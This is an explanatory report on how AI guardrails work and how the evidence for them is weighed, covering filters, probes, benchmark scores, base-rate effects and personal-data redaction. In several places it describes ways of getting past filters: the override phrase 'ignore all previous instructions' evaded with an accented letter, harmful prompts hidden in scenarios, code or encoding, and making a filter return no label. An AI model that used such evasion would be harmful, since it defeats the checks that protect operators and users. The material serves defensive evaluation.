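# Baseline and frontier AI guardrails: how they work, what evidence supports each, and how practitioners choose

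## What guardrails do and how the two tiers differ

A guardrail is a check that runs around an AI system while people are using it. It inspects the system's inputs or outputs and can block, change or redirect them. For example, a program might strip account numbers from messages before a bank's chatbot reads them, or a second, smaller model might cut off a coding assistant's reply halfway because it looks like malware. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, similarly define a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs or outputs and determines whether, and how, to act on them to reduce risk. Other writers use the word much more broadly. Krantz and Jonker (2025), in *What are AI guardrails?*, an explainer for IBM, also count cleaned training data, encryption and company governance. The narrow sense is more useful for weighing evidence because researchers can test a runtime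 check by sending it thousands of harmful prompts and counting how many get past, which they can't do with a governance policy.

Before release, developers use safety training to adjust a model's weights so that it tends to refuse harmful requests. A guardrail instead acts on the model's inputs and outputs, so an operator can add, tune or remove one without retraining the model.

### One request, step by step

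A customer might ask an online shop's assistant to refund an order and email the confirmation to a new address. The assistant is an agent, meaning a model that can call tools, in this case a payment system and a mail program. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* for its Foundry platform lists four points where a check can run: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output.

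The first check, on the input, may look for abuse, personal data, or prompt injection, which is text that a system receives as data but then processes as an instruction. A check that can only block may run alongside the model to save time. TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, describes a set-up in which a failed input check cancels the model's work midway. Redaction, however, has to finish before the model starts, because it changes the text that the model will read.

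The model then proposes a refund. Before any money moves, a check on the tool call verifies that the amount is within limits and that this user may order refunds. TrueFoundry runs this check synchronously, so the tool runs only after the check passes. Another check examines the payment system's response, because text that comes back from a tool, a web page or an email may contain an attacker's instructions.

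The output check comes last. It can catch harm that wasn't evident in the request, but it delays the reply because the system may have to hold back text until the check has passed it. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for building such checks, examines a reply in chunks of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) by default. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, point out that larger chunks require fewer checks but either delay the reply further or let more of it reach the user unchecked. An output check also runs too late to stop the refund, which has already gone through.

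Blocking is one possible response to a failed check. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, documentation for a programming framework, also covers redacting the text, asking the model to try again, and holding a tool call until someone approves it. Some operators use a fallback, which passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

Teams can easily leave gaps between the check points by accident. On Microsoft's platform, an agent's guardrail fully replaces the underlying model's guardrail. If the team that built the agent set no violence check on tool calls, none runs, however strict the model's own settings are.

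### The two tiers

The baseline tier, also called table stakes, consists of the controls that practitioners expect of any production system. The frontier tier consists of techniques that few developers run or that exist only in research. It includes the exchange classifier, which evaluates a response together with the preceding conversation; the cascade, which screens all traffic with a check that uses little compute and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more; and the activation probe, a small classifier that takes as input the protected model's internal numbers instead of its text.

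Different kinds of evidence support these techniques. Labelled benchmarks are collections of prompts or responses that people have already marked as harmful or harmless, and they measure how often a guardrail's decisions match those labels. Attack tests measure how well a guardrail withstands deliberate attempts to defeat it. They include red-teaming, in which people or programs make these attempts on the owner's behalf. Live traffic shows how a guardrail affects ordinary users, though nobody can count the harmful exchanges that went undetected. Guardrails for robots need to be tested in simulation and then on physical machines. A mathematical proof covers only the cases that meet its stated conditions, but it covers all of them. Standards and surveys record which controls organisations require or say they use, but provide little evidence of whether those controls work.

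| Technique | What it reads | Who can run it | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter on input or output (baseline) | The request alone, or the response alone | Anyone who runs an application | Labelled benchmarks |
| Redaction of personal data (baseline) | Requests, responses and tool results | Anyone who runs an application | Labelled benchmarks |
| Prompt-injection screening (baseline) | Requests, and text from tools, files and web pages | Anyone who runs an application | Attack tests |
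| Image, audio and video guardrails (frontier) | Media going in or coming out | Anyone with a classifier for that medium | Labelled benchmarks |
| Exchange classifier (frontier) | The response together with the conversation before it | Anyone who holds both sides of the exchange | Red-teaming |
| Cascade (frontier) | All traffic at the first stage, suspicious cases at the next | Anyone who holds the traffic; only the model's operator if a stage is a probe | Live traffic |
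| Activation probe (frontier) | The protected model's internal numbers | Only someone with access to the model's internals | Live traffic and red-teaming |
| Robot guardrails (frontier) | Planned actions and sensor readings | Whoever builds or operates the robot | Simulated and physical trials |
| Proofs about classifiers (frontier) | The classifier's own weights, before deployment | Anyone who has those weights | Mathematical proof |

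The column on who can run a technique matters in practice. Manohararajah and Thangarasa note that a company that builds its product on another provider's model through an API (a remote connection that returns only text) has nothing for a probe to read. Such a company can benefit from probes only if its provider runs one.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Many guardrails are classifiers, programs that label content as harmful or harmless. A classifier gives each case a score and flags the cases that score above a set threshold. Recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

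Developers can choose a threshold in at least two ways, by limiting refusals or by fixing the share of attacks to catch. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, set thresholds so that their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through. For their main tests in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) chose the threshold that flags 80% of the attacks in the training data, and then counted false alarms. Both methods are sensible, but a team that already knows how many wrongful refusals its users will tolerate will probably prefer Anthropic's.

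The flag rate is the share of all traffic that a guardrail flags, harmful or not. People sometimes confuse it with the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless traffic flagged. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% from a month of shadow deployment, in which a guardrail runs on real traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. They define the figure as "the proportion of queries refused", but Manohararajah and Thangarasa report it as the share of *harmless* queries refused. The error matters little here because the false-positive rate can't be much above the flag rate when nearly all traffic is harmless. But a low flag rate is no evidence of good recall, since a guardrail that flagged nothing would have a flag rate of zero.

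The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless cases the testers choose. Manohararajah and Thangarasa ran an open guardrail model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, on two sets of harmless prompts written to sound harmful. It flagged 23.8% of one set and 82.2% of the other. Their company is developing a competing guardrail, so their comparison between products deserves some caution, but the gap between the two test sets doesn't depend on that comparison. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports separate false-positive rates for short prompts that tend to set off false alarms, deliberately hard harmless cases, and random long-context traffic.

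### Why most flags can be wrong

Harmful requests are rare in most deployments, so even a guardrail with a low false-positive rate can flag mostly harmless exchanges. If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a guardrail with 95% recall catches 95 of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, so only about 2% of its flags are correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it flags about 500 harmless exchanges, and about 16% of its flags are correct.

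That share is called precision. With π for the proportion of traffic that is harmful (the base rate), it is

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

Better recall hardly improves precision here. If the first guardrail caught all 100 harmful exchanges instead of 95, its precision would still be about 2%, because the 5,000 false alarms would still far outnumber the correct detections.

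Axelsson (1999) made this point about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network that produced 1,000,000 log records a day, about 20 of them traces of a break-in. Even a detector that caught every trace would need a false-alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He estimated that at 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real and the security officer would have stopped checking them. Axelsson says his numbers are assumptions, but the same calculation works with other numbers.

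Abbasi and colleagues measured the same effect in detectors that check records of AI agents' tool calls for signs of hijacking. One of their detectors did respectably on a standard measure, scoring an attacked session higher than a clean one about 88% of the time. Yet even when 2% of sessions were attacked, 200 times the rate in the example above, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the mix of easy and hard harmless sessions moved its precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

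Published tests mostly don't show this, because harmful cases are common in them. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. The prompt benchmarks vary as widely. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* draws on ToxicChat, where about 7% of the prompts are toxic, and on XSTest, where 200 of 450 are unsafe. On a test where half the cases are harmful, the example guardrail, with its 95% recall and 0.5% false-positive rate, would have a precision above 99%, even though 98% of its flags are wrong on the million exchanges.

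Whether low precision matters depends on what a flag triggers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that many more false alarms may be justified when a flag prompts a callback before a large money transfer than when it blocks a routine phone call. It recommends reporting precision across a range of plausible base rates, since operators rarely know the true one, and suggests checking only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of what is checked. Cascades are appealing for the same reason. If a first-stage flag only sends the exchange to a better classifier, a false alarm uses a little computing time and the user never notices.

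### Where the tiers come from

The idea of tiers comes from practitioners, mainly consultants and vendors. *The AI Guardrails Spectrum from Prompt Filters to Lifecycle Controls* (Wondrasek, 2026) describes five stages, in order: filters on prompts and outputs, a gateway that applies one set of rules to every application, language models that judge context, a loop that turns test findings into new rules, and governance across the organisation. HackerNoon's *The Three Stages of AI Guardrails* sorts guardrails by what they control: first what an AI says, then what an agent does, then what many agents do together. Flowable, a software vendor, also has three levels but grades them by technique, starting with simple rules such as length limits and blocklists.

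These schemes come from experience and opinion, and they don't agree. Wondrasek puts output filtering in the lowest tier, while Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Build AI Prompt Guardrails* lists response filtering among its advanced controls. No standard appears to fix where the baseline ends, and according to Artificial Analysis there is no common standard for evaluating guardrail models either. The line between baseline and frontier is a convention that changes over time. Dong and colleagues described in 2024 how Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, takes both a model's input and its output, so part of what makes an exchange classifier has been available to ordinary developers for some time. Microsoft labels its checks on tool calls and tool responses as previews, although an agent that can spend money clearly needs them.

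Much of the disagreement comes from the word "mature", which people use to mean that a control is widely used, sophisticated, or well tested. The tiers sort techniques by how widely organisations use them, so a technique's tier is often a poor guide to how sophisticated or well tested it is.

Prompt-injection screening is widely used but offers little assurance. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* calls guardrails the most common mitigation against prompt injection, but says they fall short. Few developers use activation probes, although the linear kind is a very simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. Cunningham and colleagues put a system built on such a probe through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and a month of live traffic. Even allowing for Anthropic testing its own product, that is far more evidence than most baseline filters have. Proofs are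 more sophisticated, but Dong and colleagues observed that existing guardrails seldom came with provable guarantees of any kind.

Some vendors' ladders also rate how well a team can operate its controls. Swiftward's *AI Control Maturity Model* (2026) gives products credit for keeping old versions of a policy and for offering a shadow mode. These features bear directly on testing, though they have little to do with how sophisticated the classifier is. With a shadow mode, an operator can measure the flag rate on its own traffic and have people review a sample of the flags before the guardrail refuses any customers.

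## Benchmark tests of text filters on input and output

A text filter takes in a user's prompt or a model's response and returns a decision on whether to let it through. Some filters are lists of forbidden phrases, and others are language models with billions of parameters. Developers compare them mainly by running them on benchmarks and counting the mistakes.

### How the filters work

The simplest filters search for forbidden words or patterns, which are templates that match many variants of a phrase. In a September 2026 tutorial, Red Hat started with one pattern, the phrase "ignore all previous instructions", and a single accented letter got past it. A list of 35 patterns caught three blunt attacks and missed four reworded ones. It also blocked four harmless questions, including one from a user trying to turn off a stuck webcam filter. Pattern lists are still useful because they're fast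 (the single-pattern check took about 6 milliseconds) and an operator can see exactly which rule matched.

A small classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following written rules. Red Hat's tutorial replaced the patterns with a classifier of about 200 million parameters, trained to detect prompt injection and set to block anything that scored above 0.5. It classified 12 of the 13 prompts correctly and took about 90 milliseconds for each on a laptop. The tutorial included eight of the prompts to show the patterns failing, so the result is an illustration rather than a fair comparison.

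Larger filters are general language models fine-tuned to label content. *Defensive M2S* (2026) traces this approach to Meta's Llama Guard, which began with six categories of harm. The filter takes instructions, a list of categories and the conversation to be judged, and returns a short verdict such as "unsafe" with the name of a category. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and NVIDIA's Nemotron models work much the same way. NVIDIA says one Nemotron model covers 23 categories in nine languages.

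Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's developers trained the Qwen3Guard filter on more than 1.19 million examples. Other Qwen models supplied many of the labels by voting. To stop the filter from reacting to surface wording, the developers paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as a question about making a bomb and a question about making a cake. They also added a third label, "controversial", for content that some policies would allow and others wouldn't. They found these cases by training a stricter and a more lenient version of the filter and looking for examples on which the two disagreed. An operator can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts it as safe.

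Other filters take a written policy at run time, so an operator can change the rules without retraining. They include OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Shieldstral, a model with 3 billion parameters from the French company Mistral. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* explains that an operator writes a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the system turns the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score between zero and one. The operator can then set a threshold, as with a small classifier. The argument for this design is that material suitable for a cybersecurity tool may be harmful on a mental health platform.

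OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a more flexible model that works directly from a policy, and that the model's reasoning takes time and computing power. OpenAI also tested the models on several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if it matched the right label under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% on this strict measure, and gpt-5-thinking, a much more general model, scored 43.2%. Even allowing for the strict scoring, an operator shouldn't assume that a model that accepts a long policy will apply it reliably.

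Letting a filter reason before it gives a verdict doesn't clearly help. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), reasoning raised the score from 0.72 to 0.83 on a custom policy for game developers but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 on one for film producers.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails can chain filters of all these kinds. In this system, a "rail" is any function that returns a yes-or-no decision about a text. A configuration file lists the rails to run on the user's prompt, with their patterns, thresholds and blocked labels. The application sends the prompt to a guardrail server, which runs the rails and returns an overall decision and each rail's result. A company might put a pattern list first, then a small classifier, then a Nemotron model. One server can hold several configurations, such as one for each department.

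Chaining rails catches more harmful text but also produces more false alarms. If any rail can block a message and each of three rails wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, the chain may wrongly block up to 3% of them. Running the rails one after another also increases the total delay.

### What F1 measures and what it hides

Most benchmark results come as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number. It is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either is low:

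F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Two filters can have the same F1 score but make different errors. Suppose a test contains 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. A lenient filter catches 70 of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5 harmless ones, so its precision is 93% (70/75), its recall is 70%, and its F1 is 0.80. A strict filter catches 90 and wrongly flags 35, so its precision is 72% (90/125), its recall is 90%, and its F1 is also 0.80. The strict filter misses a third as many harmful prompts as the lenient one but wrongly flags seven times as many harmless ones.

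The tie depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. If that share were 7%, as in ToxicChat, and both filters kept their error rates, the lenient filter's F1 would fall to about 0.59 and the strict filter's to about 0.27. F1 scores from different datasets therefore aren't comparable, even for the same filter.

Real filters show the same problem. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined nine safety datasets into GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples. Before any extra training, Google's ShieldGemma-9B had a higher F1 than Llama Guard 3 8B (75.6 to 69.9 on a scale of 100) but a lower accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right (63.7% to 70.0%). Together, these figures imply that harmless samples correctly let through made up about 8% of the test set for ShieldGemma and 35% for Llama Guard. ShieldGemma therefore had the higher F1 even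 though it blocked most of the harmless samples.

*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of the reasoning and answers that reasoning models produce, likewise found ShieldGemma's recall much higher than its precision. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that ShieldGemma-9B erred the other way, letting through 96% of harmless prompts but catching only 32% of harmful ones. The two studies used different data and gave the filter different instructions. When Young tried seven versions of the instructions on the smaller ShieldGemma-2B, its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard-8B's varied by only one point. For a filter as sensitive to instructions as ShieldGemma, a published score reflects both the model and the instructions used in the test.

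### The Artificial Analysis comparison

Artificial Analysis ran its comparison of guardrail models in June 2026 in partnership with NVIDIA, and the comparison included several of NVIDIA's models. It says it carried out the analysis independently, and it published the prompts it used. The datasets and nearly all the models are open, so readers can repeat the test.

Each model classified the same 7,232 prompts. Of these, 5,083 came from ToxicChat, which uses prompts from a chatbot's public demo. Another 1,699 came from WildGuardTest, where some prompts were written by people and others are synthetic. The other 450 came from XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts containing words that often appear in unsafe requests. The headline score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the three datasets. This prevents ToxicChat from outweighing the other two, but each XSTest prompt counts about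 eleven times as much as each ToxicChat prompt, and no real product would receive this mixture of prompts.

Artificial Analysis measured delay separately, on 450 prompts drawn equally from the three datasets. It sent one request at a time and recorded how long each model took to return a complete verdict. This compares models cleanly but doesn't show how they would handle hundreds of simultaneous users. Most models were timed on the machine that ran them, but OpenAI's moderation service was available only through a remote API, so its times aren't fully comparable with the others.

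The models also didn't all receive the same kind of instructions. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard used their built-in categories, while Artificial Analysis wrote the policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's policy covered more kinds of harm than the four Google advertises for it, so a poor result may reflect the policy as much as the model.

Artificial Analysis presents its scores in charts and concludes that no single guardrail is best for every product. Developers' reports give written figures for many of the same models on two of the datasets. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

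| Filter | ToxicChat prompts | WildGuardTest prompts | WildGuardTest responses | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.8 | 76.4 | 69.5 | Qwen Team |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.3 | 73.0 | 66.4 | Qwen Team |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 69.4 | 54.2 | 49.9 | Qwen Team |
| WildGuard-7B | 70.8 | 88.9 | 75.4 | Qwen Team |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | 68.9 | 88.9 | 78.9 | Qwen Team |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose mode | 82.8 | 85.6 | 77.3 | Qwen Team |
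| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | not reported | 85 | 77 | NVIDIA |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.9 | not reported | not reported | OpenAI |

The choice of dataset can reverse the ranking of two filters. ShieldGemma leads Llama Guard 4 by 18 points on ToxicChat and trails it by 19 on WildGuardTest prompts. WildGuard does well on WildGuardTest, but the Allen Institute for AI made both the filter and the test.

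The two Qwen3Guard rows are even more telling because they describe the same model. Treating controversial content as safe raises its score by 14 points on ToxicChat but lowers it by 15 on another dataset, Aegis. Much of what these benchmarks measure is whether a filter's policy matches the labellers'. Qwen Team suggests that prompt labels differ so much because some labellers allow a borderline prompt on the assumption that the model will respond safely, while others want to stop it before it reaches the model. An operator with a good output check can probably use the more lenient policy.

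Qwen Team reports a headline average of 90.0 for Qwen3Guard-8B on seven English prompt datasets, using whichever mode scored higher on each dataset. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older filter. An operator who knows its own policy can choose the right mode, but it has to choose before knowing which mode will score higher.

Mistral more recently compared filters by their average F1 over a set of text benchmarks. The Decoder reports that Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b tied at 84.9, followed by Qwen3Guard-8B at 84.0, Nemotron 3.5 at 83.3 and Llama Guard 4 at 69.1. Mistral ran this test itself, and the top four scores are too close to guide a choice among those models. Llama Guard 4 scored much lower, and it also trailed in Qwen Team's tests.

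XSTest is the most useful of the three datasets for measuring over-blocking. NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3.5 scores 0.85 on it for both accuracy and F1. If NVIDIA used the full set, those rounded figures imply that the filter wrongly flagged about 17% to 28% of the safe prompts. The safe prompts are deliberately difficult, so the rate would be lower for ordinary users. Operators of medical or security products should take the figure more seriously, because their customers often use alarming words.

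Artificial Analysis tested the models only on prompts, leaving the response field empty for models that could also judge responses. The results therefore don't show how well these models work as output filters. In the table, every filter with both scores has a lower F1 on WildGuardTest's responses than on its prompts. Part of that drop occurs because harmful cases are rarer among the responses, which lowers F1 even when a filter's error rates stay the same. NVIDIA reports higher accuracy on responses than on prompts (0.92 against 0.86) despite the lower F1.

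### New wording and new datasets

A filter may score well because it recognises harmful requests, or because it recognises how people usually phrase them. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in a preliminary test of an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard. They gave the filter 100 harmful prompts in plain English, and it caught 72%. They then transformed each prompt in three ways that preserved the request. The filter caught 50% of the prompts wrapped in an invented scenario, 20% of those embedded in program code and 12% of those that were encoded.

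The drop is large even for such a small sample. But the test included no harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked all code would have scored very well on the code-based attacks. The protected model may also still refuse a harmful prompt that gets past the filter.

The test was also easy for Llama Guard because Yang and colleagues applied known techniques once, without adjusting them to the filter. A determined attacker would try a prompt, see whether it was blocked, and revise it. A fixed list of prompts cannot measure how well a filter withstands this, so even a very high benchmark score is weak evidence that the filter would stop such an attacker.

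Yang and colleagues propose a filter that keeps learning after deployment. It compares a prompt's internal representation with those of its training examples, treats a prompt that lies far from all of them as a possible new attack, and updates a small part of its weights. In their tests, it needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, while Llama Guard needed four. However, a filter that learns from live traffic could give attackers a way to influence its training.

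Young tested ten open filters on a wider range of prompts. One of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts but only 33.8% of 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request as business or research. Young suggests that the developers may have tuned their filters to public benchmarks, or trained them on the test prompts, but acknowledges that the data can't prove it.

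Accuracy on the two sets isn't directly comparable, because harmless prompts made up 38% of the public set and only 7% of the new one. A filter that rarely flags anything would lose accuracy on the new set even if it were equally good at spotting harm in both. Young's totals make it possible to estimate recall separately. For Qwen3Guard-8B, recall fell from about 90% to around a third. Llama Guard 3 8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but its recall was poor on both sets, at between a fifth and a quarter.

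Some of the new labels are also debatable. Young's examples of hard attacks include a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information). Many operators would want their assistant to answer that question. The study shows that Qwen3Guard handles indirect requests much worse than blunt ones, but the size of the gap depends partly on one researcher's view of what a filter should block.

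Young recommends giving more weight to how well a filter generalises than to its overall accuracy, and suggests using IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which had the smallest gap, where new attacks are likely. This seems like bad advice, because a small gap is useful only if the filter performs well on both sets of prompts. Granite-Guardian classified only half of the harmful prompts and two thirds of the harmless ones correctly.

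Two of the ten filters also sometimes answered the harmful prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and the same Granite model in 11.1%. Young calls this a dangerous new kind of jailbreak. An application that accepts only a "safe" or "unsafe" label would discard the answer, so the user would never see it. But the application still needs a rule for when the filter returns no usable label. If it lets the message through, an attacker can bypass the filter by causing it to return something other than a label.

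Mo and colleagues tested how well filters generalise to new datasets by training several on seven of GuardZoo's sources and holding out the other two, ToxicChat and an OpenAI moderation dataset. Qwen3Guard-8B reached an F1 of 91.3 on test cases from the training sources but 36.9 on the held-out ones. Its accuracy on the held-out cases was still 81.5%, because at least three quarters of them were harmless and it let most of those through. Llama Guard 3 8B, with the same training, fell less, from 90.5 to 66.1, and its accuracy on the held-out cases was 84.8%. These figures imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 37% as many harmful held-out cases as Llama Guard, so its recall on them was at most about 37%.

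Part of the drop occurs because harmful cases are scarcer in the new datasets, as explained in the F1 example. But the extra training may also have made the filter worse. Qwen Team's untuned version of the same filter scored 68.9 or 82.8 on ToxicChat, depending on the mode. The comparison is loose because Mo and colleagues relabelled the data and added a second dataset. Even so, a team that trains a filter further on its own examples should also test it on data from other sources, since a good score on familiar material could hide such a loss.

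Mo and colleagues' system sends each case to one or more of five specialist filters, covering areas such as cybersecurity and physical harm. Its best version scored 66.3 on the unfamiliar datasets, almost the same as the retrained Llama Guard. It was better at identifying the specific kind of harm, which is useful if different teams handle different reports. For deciding only whether to block or allow, it offered almost no improvement over the best single filter.

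*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 filters on 79,331 samples and treats recall as the critical measure, arguing that a missed harm is worse than a false alarm. A Qwen filter with 4 billion parameters had the highest recall, 83.97%, which means it missed about one harmful sample in six. Even in a benchmark this large, recall is a poor way to choose a filter without the false-positive rate.

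Harm that develops over a conversation is harder to test for, because a user can divide a harmful request among several messages that are each acceptable alone. Young and Artificial Analysis both tested only single messages, though Artificial Analysis says future benchmarks should cover conversations and tool calls, among other things. GuardZoo includes longer conversations and records of agents' actions, but its headline scores combine them with single prompts, so a filter could score well and still miss harmful requests spread over many messages.

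## Benchmark tests of personal-data redaction

A redaction filter finds personal data in a text and removes or replaces it, leaving the rest for the model to use. Developers often call this data personally identifiable information (PII).

### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose a customer writes, "I'm Maria Keller from Leeds, and you charged my card 4111 1111 1111 1111 twice." An operator could redact the personal data in this message with Presidio, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft. According to Presidio's *Text anonymization*, the toolkit runs recognisers that use patterns, word lists, checksums, trained models and surrounding words.

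A pattern recogniser finds the 16 digits. Many long numbers look like card numbers, so the recogniser also runs a checksum, an arithmetic test that genuine card numbers pass. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10. Here it's 30, so the number passes. Only about one in ten random numbers would pass. Many national identity numbers also have checksums.

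Names and places have no fixed format, so a trained recogniser labels "Maria Keller" as a person and "Leeds" as a location from how the sentence uses them. Nearby words also help identify numbers, as when the word "card" makes it more likely that the digits beside it are a card number. Context matters most for identifiers with little structure, such as a driver's licence number, which Microsoft notes could be any nine-digit number. Microsoft also warns that Presidio may still flag harmless values by mistake.

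A second module then deletes, replaces, hashes or encrypts whatever the recognisers found. With replacement, the model might receive "I'm [PERSON_1] from [LOCATION_1], and you charged my card [CARD_1] twice", which is enough to handle the complaint. The numbers distinguish one person from another. An example in Presidio's documentation without numbering replaces both names in "My name is Bond, James Bond" with "BIP", so a reader can't tell whether they belong to the same person.

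Such placeholders can work as reversible tokens. The application keeps a table that links each placeholder to the original text, and puts "Maria Keller" back into the model's reply before the customer sees it. LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, has a *data_anonymizer* that adds a stored table to Presidio. Presidio can also encrypt an identifier and decrypt it later. Anyone who obtains the table or the key can undo the redaction, so the operator has to protect it as carefully as the original data. Hashing has no key, but phone numbers are few enough that an attacker could hash them all and look for a match, unless the program mixes in a secret value.

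### Newer trained redactors

In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) released the weights of Privacy Filter, a language model it had converted into a classifier. The model labels every token of a text in one pass, using eight categories such as person, phone number and "secret" (passwords and access keys). The labels also mark where an identifier begins and ends, and a final step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels, which makes the filter less likely to mask only half of a phone number. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, so users can redact text without sending it to another machine. Operators can trade recall against precision at run time, but they have to retrain the model to change what the categories cover.

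General language models can also redact text, but a larger model isn't necessarily better. In *PRvL* (2025), a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters found 96.9% of identifiers, while BERT-NER, an older and much smaller recogniser, found 98.2%. Recall was much lower in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025), which used a harder multilingual test. RECAP, a hybrid detector, reached 60.5%, GPT-4o with a plain prompt 43.7%, and trained recognisers 36.2%. The recognisers did badly partly because they could assign only generic labels such as person and location.

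### Where the filter runs

Redacting a prompt before the model sees it keeps personal data away from the model and the company that hosts it. The filter has to be fast and leave enough meaning for a useful answer, so reversible placeholders work well at this stage. An application can also refuse the prompt. In *LLM guardrails*, a guide from the monitoring company Datadog, Sobolik and George describe an input check that rejects prompts containing card numbers.

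For retrieved documents, OpenAI suggests redacting text before storing or indexing it. The operator can then run a slow detector once and have people check the output. But every user gets the same redacted copy, including those entitled to see the names, such as payroll clerks.

On output, the filter looks for data the user didn't supply, such as an access key the model found in a file. Sobolik and George suggest using pattern matching to remove such secrets. This check should run before the application restores any placeholders, or it will mask the customer's name again.

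The model doesn't need logs to answer the user, so an operator can redact them heavily and irreversibly. Logs also tend to outlast the conversation and reach more employees, so a missed identifier may stay exposed for a long time.

### Recall per identifier and per document

OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter had 98.0% recall and 94.0% precision on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark in six languages. But a document usually contains several identifiers, and missing one may be enough to expose someone. If a filter catches each identifier with probability r, independently of the others, it catches all n identifiers in a document with probability rⁿ. With 98% recall, it would completely clean about 90% of documents with 5 identifiers (0.98⁵) and about 67% of those with 20 (0.98²⁰). To clean 99% of the 20-identifier documents, it would need a recall of about 99.95%.

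In practice, misses aren't independent. A filter that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it throughout the document. For the same recall, this leaves more documents fully redacted, but each document with misses exposes more.

OpenAI's 98% recall is also measured per token, not per whole identifier. Its recall is lower in every language tested, from 93.7% for Dutch to 96.9% for French. These results by language are almost certainly for whole identifiers, because their F1 scores average 0.926, exactly the overall F1 score that OpenAI gives for whole identifiers. Average recall is then about 96%, and the chance of fully cleaning a 20-identifier document drops to about 45%. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because a mask that covers one word too many also counts as an error.

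### Results by type and language

OpenAI also tested how much Privacy Filter relies on nearby words, using three sets of about 1,200 short English examples each. The identifier stood alone in one set, came after a clue ("This is my home landline number: ...") in another, and came before the clue in the third. The table shows recall.

| Identifier | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
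| Email address | 96.2% | 100% | 97.4% |
| Person's name | 88.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| Private web or IP address | 83.5% | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Account number | 79.7% | 100% | 91.6% |
| Password or access key | 36.1% | 70.8% | 41.6% |
| Phone number | 31.8% | 91.9% | 57.4% |
| Date | 22.0% | 89.4% | 49.6% |
| Street address | 21.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% |

These are toy examples, but the situation is common in chat. When an assistant asks for a phone number, the customer usually types only the digits. If the application filters each message separately, the filter doesn't receive the assistant's request, which indicates that the digits are a phone number.

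Unusual formatting also lowers recall, which was 63.1% when extra spaces split the identifier and 67.4% when words replaced the digits. In a multilingual version of the clue-first test, recall was 95.6% in English and ranged from 71.5% (Turkish) to 82.1% (Korean) in the other eleven languages. OpenAI elsewhere reports 86.3% for what appears to be the same English test, so the size of the gap between English and the other languages is uncertain.

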